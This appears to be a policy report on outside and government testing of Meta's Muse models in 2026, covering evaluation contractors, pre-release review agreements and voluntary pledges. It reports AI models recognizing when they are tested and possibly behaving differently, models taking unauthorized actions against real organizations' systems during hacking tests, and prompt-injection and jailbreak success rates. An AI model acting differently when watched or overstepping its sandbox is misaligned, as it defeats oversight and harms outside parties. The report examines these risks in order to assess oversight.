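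*Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (Laurent, 2026) dates version 1.2 to 5 August, 27 days after the previous version, and version 1.3 to 2 September, 28 days after that. Even the least demanding audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes a few weeks to a few months, so an outside team that started on release day might still be working when the next version came out.

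In October, Meta released Muse Wonder through its API as well. It is Meta's most capable model series, so it clearly falls within the framework. The latest release, Muse Ember, from 9 November, may not. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes it as a cheap model for repetitive work such as reading long documents, so it probably doesn't exceed Meta's existing models in any risk area.

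### Apollo Research and a model that recognizes tests

Most of the outside specialists named in the April report helped Meta build tests or interpret results. Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio advised on chemical and biological risks, and Charlemagne Labs designed a test of how well a model can run a scam. Meta ran the chemical and biological tests itself. Apollo Research and Irregular came closer to outside evaluation because they tested Muse Spark with their own methods.

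Apollo, an AI safety organization, found that Muse Spark often recognized that it was being tested, and that its rate of this "evaluation awareness" was the highest Apollo had observed. Any reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

In its own tests, Meta found that Muse Spark voiced a suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of those from internal ones. It then examined 20 evaluations and found signs in three of them that awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour. These three were mostly external tests with published materials, and none concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

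Meta suggested that the published materials may have contributed, since the model could have seen them in training. That explanation fits Meta's own figures but fits Apollo's result less well, because Meta describes the Apollo tests as internal to Apollo. Apollo's tests may resemble published ones closely enough for the model to recognize the style. Or Muse Spark may be good at recognizing tests in general, in which case keeping a test private would help less than Meta hopes.

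The follow-up also relies on the model's written reasoning, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it there. Finding no effect in 17 evaluations doesn't prove there was none. Meta acknowledged a version of this problem, saying it could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

Apollo's work is still the best example of what an outsider added to Meta's testing. In Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, Muse Spark almost never said it suspected it was being tested, so Meta might have considered the problem minor if it had relied on those tests alone. But Apollo's finding did not delay the launch, and the public learned of it through Meta's report.

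### Irregular, Gray Swan and the terms of their work

Irregular tested Muse Spark's hacking ability in what it called a "new collaboration" with Meta. It used its own tools and ran each challenge 20 times. Besides the ten multi-stage attacks, it set 27 shorter tasks, and Muse Spark solved 19 of them at least once. Meta reran the challenges with its own tools and found no significant difference, which is useful evidence that neither team missed much.

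The two companies' accounts differ on how many hard tasks Muse Spark solved. Irregular wrote that the model solved four of the six shorter tasks it classed as hard or expert-level. Meta reported that it solved one of 12 hard challenges across both sets. The companies probably labeled difficulty differently, but outsiders can't check this.

The conclusions match more closely. Both companies wrote that Muse Spark "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape", and Irregular added that its results were consistent with Meta's assessment under the framework. Muse Spark's failure on all ten multi-stage attacks supports this conclusion, but the shared wording suggests that the two texts were not written independently.

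Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an undated post on the July model, reached the same conclusion, that there was no material change in the threat. Muse Spark 1.1 had completed one multi-stage attack. If Irregular again ran ten scenarios 20 times each, the 0.5% in Meta's table means one success in 200 runs. Irregular also found that the model "notably boosts the performance of highly skilled practitioners on complex tasks", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Meta's own rating was less reassuring than its contractor's conclusion, since Meta could not rule out high risk.

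Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested resistance to prompt injection with its ART benchmark, which draws on attacks from a public competition. In April, 6.7% of single attempts succeeded against Muse Spark, compared with 1.2% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. At Muse Spark's rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.933¹⁰). Meta treated the result as a baseline because Meta AI could not yet act through users' other accounts and tools. By July, when it could, Meta reported a rate of 0.3% for Muse Spark 1.1.

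The usefulness of such work depends on its terms, and Meta's summaries and Irregular's posts reveal few of them.

| | Apollo Research | Irregular | Gray Swan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Behaviour and evaluation awareness | Hacking | Prompt injection |
| Access | Own tests; level of access not stated | Own tests and tools | Own benchmark; level of access not stated |
| Time allowed | Not stated | Typically 48 to 72 hours for its evaluations | Not stated |
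| Payment | Not stated | Calls the AI companies its customers; no fee stated | Not stated |
| Publication | Meta reported the main finding | Short posts of its own; right to publish criticism not stated | Meta reported the scores |

Irregular's typical turnaround of two or three days comes from a later post about its work for all its clients. That is enough time to run thousands of automated attempts, but it leaves little time to study unexpected behaviour or design a new test in response.

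### Tests from a company Meta partly owns

Some of the tests in Meta's reports come from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025 for a stake of about 49%. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, is now Meta's Chief AI Officer.

Scale created FORTRESS, which measures how readily a model gives dangerous answers, and co-developed MASK with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta also used PropensityBench, which researchers from the university and Scale built. PropensityBench tests whether a model under pressure will choose a dangerous tool over a safe one.

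The connection doesn't appear to have produced favourable scores. Muse Spark's risk score on FORTRESS in April was 20.3, worse than GPT-5.4's 14.8 and Claude Opus 4.6's 13.0. MASK came out before Meta's investment, and other companies use it. Anyone can run a published test on a competing model and compare the results.

The "third-party" label is harder to defend. In the July report, the section on third-party red teaming against jailbreaks consists of a single test, FORTRESS. Meta wrote that third-party red teaming "further confirms" the model's improved resistance, but on this evidence the work came from Scale, a company Meta half owns. A reader would expect "third-party" to mean a company without such a tie. Scale's commercial ties to Meta would also make it fail the minimum terms in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* as an evaluator of Meta's models. Gray Swan's section of the July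 report is a better example of outside work.

### The August 2026 breach

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another organization's systems. Irregular had set up the test environment, and an error had left it connected to the internet. Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the organization's internal systems. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 the same day it confirmed the incident.

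Meta's public account was brief. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" and promised a "full retrospective once we have all the facts". Meta does not appear to have published the retrospective by early December.

Irregular gave more detail in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Johnson (2026) covered on 17 August in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The test asked a model to attack an invented company, but the name Irregular had chosen also belonged to a real web domain. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real target for part of the exercise. The post doesn't name Meta, but a spokesperson told The Record, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say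 if there were more*, that the incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

By Irregular's account, the models did not set out to escape. They assumed they were in a simulation when their actions were real, and did damage as a result. Irregular has an obvious interest in presenting the episode as a mix-up over a name, but it also admits that the mistake was its own. Apollo's finding matters here because a model that often suspects a test could be more prone to mistaking a real system for a simulation. This adds to researchers' usual worry that a model will recognize a test and behave too well.

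Irregular wrote that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But an evaluation involves thousands of runs, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Irregular also pointed out that software for detecting attacks is of limited use when nearly everything in the logs is supposed to be an attack.

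Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and arguing for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a timeline, complete transcripts and the name of any federal agency Meta had notified. She also asked whether Meta staff had watched the tests in real time and who at Meta could approve a test with weakened refusals, which is unclear from the framework. She requested a written reply by 7 September, but a senator's letter does not compel an answer, and it is unclear whether Meta sent one.

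### What the breach revealed about hired testers

The public heard about the breach from journalists and the developers before it heard from Irregular, whose test had gone wrong. Irregular wrote that it had timed its post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". A hired tester that waits for its clients before reporting its own mistake might also wait before reporting a client's, though the delay may have been ordinary courtesy, or good practice while victims secured their systems. The Record reported that the firm declined to go into details when asked whether any other clients were affected.

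AI companies also depend heavily on a few testing firms. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta* noted that Irregular lists Google as a customer too. Because the same firm tests several of the most capable models, one badly chosen company name led to incidents at three developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described the pressure this put on the industry. The concentration lets Irregular compare models on identical private tests, but it also leaves the firm dependent on a few large clients.

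The developers' own oversight failed as well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the companies took to notice and that they had not monitored the models in real time. A developer that hires an outside firm to run a dangerous test is still responsible for supervising it.

None of this is a good argument for keeping tests in-house. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI ran itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test by AISI, a public institute, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorized actions online. Anyone who tests a model's hacking ability under realistic conditions runs this risk, so rules on containment would need to cover AI companies, outside firms and public institutes.

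Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, found three incidents involving Irregular's environment and reported them on 30 July, before any journalist had. It also planned an independent review by METR. Meta confirmed its incident six days later, gave no figure for how many runs it had checked, and mentioned no outside review in its statement. Irregular typically tests models before release, so the breach may well have happened before Muse Spark 1.1 went on sale on 9 July. If so, when Meta rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", it either didn't know about the breach or didn't mention it in its summary of that risk.

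## Government access to Meta's models before release

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for income, so it avoids the main conflict of interest that hired firms such as Irregular face. In Britain and the United States, however, it needs a developer's permission to test a model that isn't public yet. Meta has supported such testing in principle since 2023. But in June 2026 it was reportedly the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the US government test its models, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed an agreement since.

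Much of what the public knows about this comes from unnamed sources, partly because governments say little about which models they test.

### What government testers can add

Some of the knowledge testers need is secret. Meta's employees can't check whether a model has correctly described a working nuclear weapon, because US law classifies the designs. A government physicist can write the questions and recognize a right answer. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on such tests since 2024. Intelligence agencies also know which hacking groups exist and what limits them, while Meta has to guess.

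In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Government testers can also compare different companies' models. CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Meta can test a rival's public model, but it can't get an unreleased model or a version of a closed model with its safeguards removed. When Meta tested Muse Spark on its most dangerous chemical and biological tasks in April, it compared the results with those of an open-weight model. An institute with the right agreements could also have used unrestricted versions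 of the leading closed models.

Britain's AISI has published results of this kind. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI could make this comparison because it had tested other companies' models on the same exercise.

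That summer AISI also reported 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the totals don't reliably show which model is more dangerous. But AISI had switched off important safeguards on both models, so neither company could have made the comparison alone.

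Government testers have their own interests, though. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and part of its job is to track international competition in AI. So it might hesitate to embarrass an American company it sees as racing China.

### Britain and the Bletchley agreement

At the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies, including Meta, had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Many people took this to mean that AISI, which Britain was then setting up, would get to test each company's next models.

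In April 2024 Politico reported that Meta and OpenAI were about to release new models and that neither had given AISI access for testing beforehand. It cited four unnamed people close to the matter. The report also said that Anthropic hadn't given AISI early access to its March models. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April, with open weights.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. He didn't explicitly confirm that the UK's AISI had gone without access to Llama 3, but his remark reads more like a defence of withholding access than a denial.

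The objection has some merit, because a dozen governments each testing every model for a month would be a serious burden. But governments can test jointly, as the British and American institutes did later in 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so each developer dealt with one exercise instead of two.

It is less clear that Meta broke a promise. The official summary of the Bletchley session supports government testing in general terms but doesn't clearly commit any named company to submitting future models to AISI. Sunak's announcement went further than the summary, and he had a political interest in making the summit look successful. But people in AI policy, including some at AISI, reportedly believed the companies had made such a commitment, and the companies seem to have done little to correct them.

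Some people with inside knowledge also reportedly disputed Politico's article in private, saying that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. Even if they were right, the other company may not have been Meta. On the available evidence, Meta probably failed to meet an expectation it had allowed to form, which is less serious than breaking a specific promise.

The British government has since become more guarded about which models it tests. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister responsible replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

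AISI may have tested Llama 4 or Muse Spark even though there is no public evidence that it did. Keeping tests secret may help AISI, since a company will more readily give AISI access to an unreleased model if it trusts AISI to keep quiet. But secrecy also lets a company refuse access without the public finding out.

### The American agreements

In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. A similar agreement would have been the natural next step for Meta if its main relationship was with the institute. The announcement did not include Meta, which had released Llama 3.1 405B, then its most capable model, a month earlier.

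The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in 2025 and renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which left Meta as the notable company without one.

The White House was drafting an executive order on reviewing new models after Mythos showed unusual skill at hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the draft's voluntary vetting system, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The White House paused the order in late May. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the delay to lobbying by Zuckerberg, Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks, citing people familiar with the matter.

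If those accounts are right, Zuckerberg helped block a review that companies could have declined, which weakens the view that Meta objects only to mandatory reviews. But the accounts don't show which provisions he disliked, and a voluntary review can become hard to refuse once every competitor accepts it.

An order Trump signed on 2 June lets developers offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the government may classify the benchmarks used to decide.

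On 22 June the *New York Times* reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models and that every other major American developer had already agreed to do so. According to Herald Business, the newspaper cited multiple anonymous sources in reporting that the government had exchanged confidential emails with Meta. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) describes "tense negotiations" between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department.

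Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said the company shared the goal of advancing American leadership in "robust and secure frontier AI". Meta had not yet signed the agreement when it said "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which became the headline of Hale (2026).

Meta has not explained the delay, but it may have feared government restrictions. That month the government, which considered Anthropic's two most capable models dangerous, ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic found the order so impractical that it switched both models off worldwide. A developer could reasonably worry that giving the government early access would lead to a similar order, though refusing to cooperate might also provoke one.

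Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced an agreement by early December. CAISI publicized its agreements with the other developers, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that Meta hadn't signed one, but Meta and CAISI could have reached an agreement without announcing it. It is also unclear whether CAISI has tested any Muse model before release, with or without a formal agreement.

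Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, 17 days after the *Times* report. Under an agreement signed after that report, the government could have had access to the model before release for at most about half of the 30 days the order allows.

### A framework the public can't read

On 4 August Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss how the reviews would work. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to a voluntary framework. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented it, and it isn't public whether Meta was one of them. If Meta did agree, that would be the clearest sign so far that it accepts government review before release. It is unclear whether the framework replaced the agreement Meta had been negotiating with CAISI.

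Forlini (2026) reported that day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people briefed on its contents. By their accounts, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One of them told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and should send it as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, then reviews it in a high-security environment that logs every access. The developer's staff may have only limited use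 of the model during the review.

The reported framework has a fairly definite timeline and asks for nearly finished models, whereas six days later Zuckerberg proposed sharing checkpoints without a rigid timeline. Meta may have accepted the framework while hoping for something looser.

The 30-day review would also fit poorly with Meta's summer schedule. Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 each came out less than 30 days after the previous version, so full reviews would have overlapped. The government would probably skip minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, was numbered like a minor update but brought a large gain in hacking ability.

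Nolan's sources also indicated that the framework leaves out open-weight models. If so, it wouldn't have covered Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October, but it might have covered the closed Muse Wonder Full. The safety case for covering open-weight models is stronger, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The exclusion might help or hurt Meta commercially. Companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles if they released open models, but customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

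Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the reviews publicly. In September, organizations on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

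Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass published ones and some questions may contain classified information. Neither reason explains why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers, or what happens when reviewers find a danger. Without those details, Meta could say it follows the framework and nobody outside could check.

### From government review to private audits

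In the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg called Trump to raise concerns about a proposed national AI regulator, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, which summarizes a Politico report. Politico's source was an unnamed senior White House official. By then officials were considering two alternatives, one like FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms fund to oversee themselves, and one like Hollywood's voluntary film ratings.

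Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September. Citing a source familiar with the matter, Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg had started thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before.

Duball describes a four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies would adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and how well the models follow instructions, and would give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outside evaluators would carry out assessments, and an independent board-level committee would review progress reports.

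The promise of outside evaluation matters most for Meta because its own framework gives outsiders no fixed role. But private evaluators would lack the government's classified knowledge. The committee probably requires less change from Meta, since Zuckerberg had already described a similar arrangement there in August. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

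Trump also argued that the models' complexity makes it "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that such examination is difficult but feasible when developers cooperate. Zuckerberg called the pact "a start" and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, six governments and ten companies signed a more demanding pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Meta was not among them. The pledge commits signers to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also calls for oversight by those authorities and for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would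 make companies easier to compare.

| Developer | US pre-release testing agreement | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Google | May 2026 | Signed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not listed | Signed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed | Not listed |
| Meta | Not signed by late June 2026; unclear since | Signed | Not listed |

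Google, xAI, and the American and British governments were also absent from the Paris Call, so Meta's absence is weak evidence that it is unusually opposed to outside testing. The Call has no penalties and remains open to new signers. Still, Meta signed the pledge under which companies police one another and, at least initially, did not join the one that gives national authorities a role.

### Access gaps at other companies

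Companies with better records than Meta's have also released models without giving a government early access. Google reportedly gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing it. By the time of Gemini 3, Google DeepMind was providing access before release.

More recently, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organizations did get access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized by The Next Web. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. It limited the model to approved partners, so fewer people could misuse it than could misuse an open model. However, it had given AISI access to the earlier Mythos Preview, whose release was also restricted.

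The *Financial Times* called this the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That is hard to reconcile with the reports about Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless the newspaper didn't count those two models as major or meant only Anthropic's own models.

British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and following the Trump administration's lead. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected the trend to continue. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, a model that only CAISI tests may get a less thorough examination. But only days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Mythos 5.1 may be an exception.

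Anthropic's apparent choice resembles the policy Clegg described in 2024 of dealing with the US government and not the British one. But Anthropic already had a working agreement with the US government, and several government tests of its models had been published. There appears to be no public record of a government testing a Meta model before release.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Anthropic case supports his point, because even a company with a long record of cooperation could withhold a model without giving a reason.

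### Testing Llama after release

Once the Llama models' weights were public, governments could test them without Meta's permission. In November 2024 a new international network of AI safety institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B for its first joint exercise, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

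The exercise was mainly meant to find out whether teams in different countries would get comparable results from the same tests. It didn't measure the model's usefulness for making weapons. It took place four months after Meta released the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them.

Testing after release can replace much of what an agreement provides, because testers need no contract and can take as long as they like. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested alongside it.

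Governments could use the same approach to check Meta's own testing. If CAISI or AISI gave Muse Spark Open better tools and got much higher hacking scores than Meta had published, the public would learn that Meta's elicitation was weak. The possibility alone might make Meta's staff more careful. But governments would have to use time and computing power on a model whose release they could no longer influence, and neither institute can spare many staff from testing unreleased models.

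When Meta published the weights of all its best models, a government could at least run secret tests on them after release. Meta's best model, Muse Wonder Full, is now closed, so even those tests require Meta's cooperation. Without an agreement, a government tester has only a customer's access and couldn't use classified questions, because sending them to Meta's servers would disclose them.
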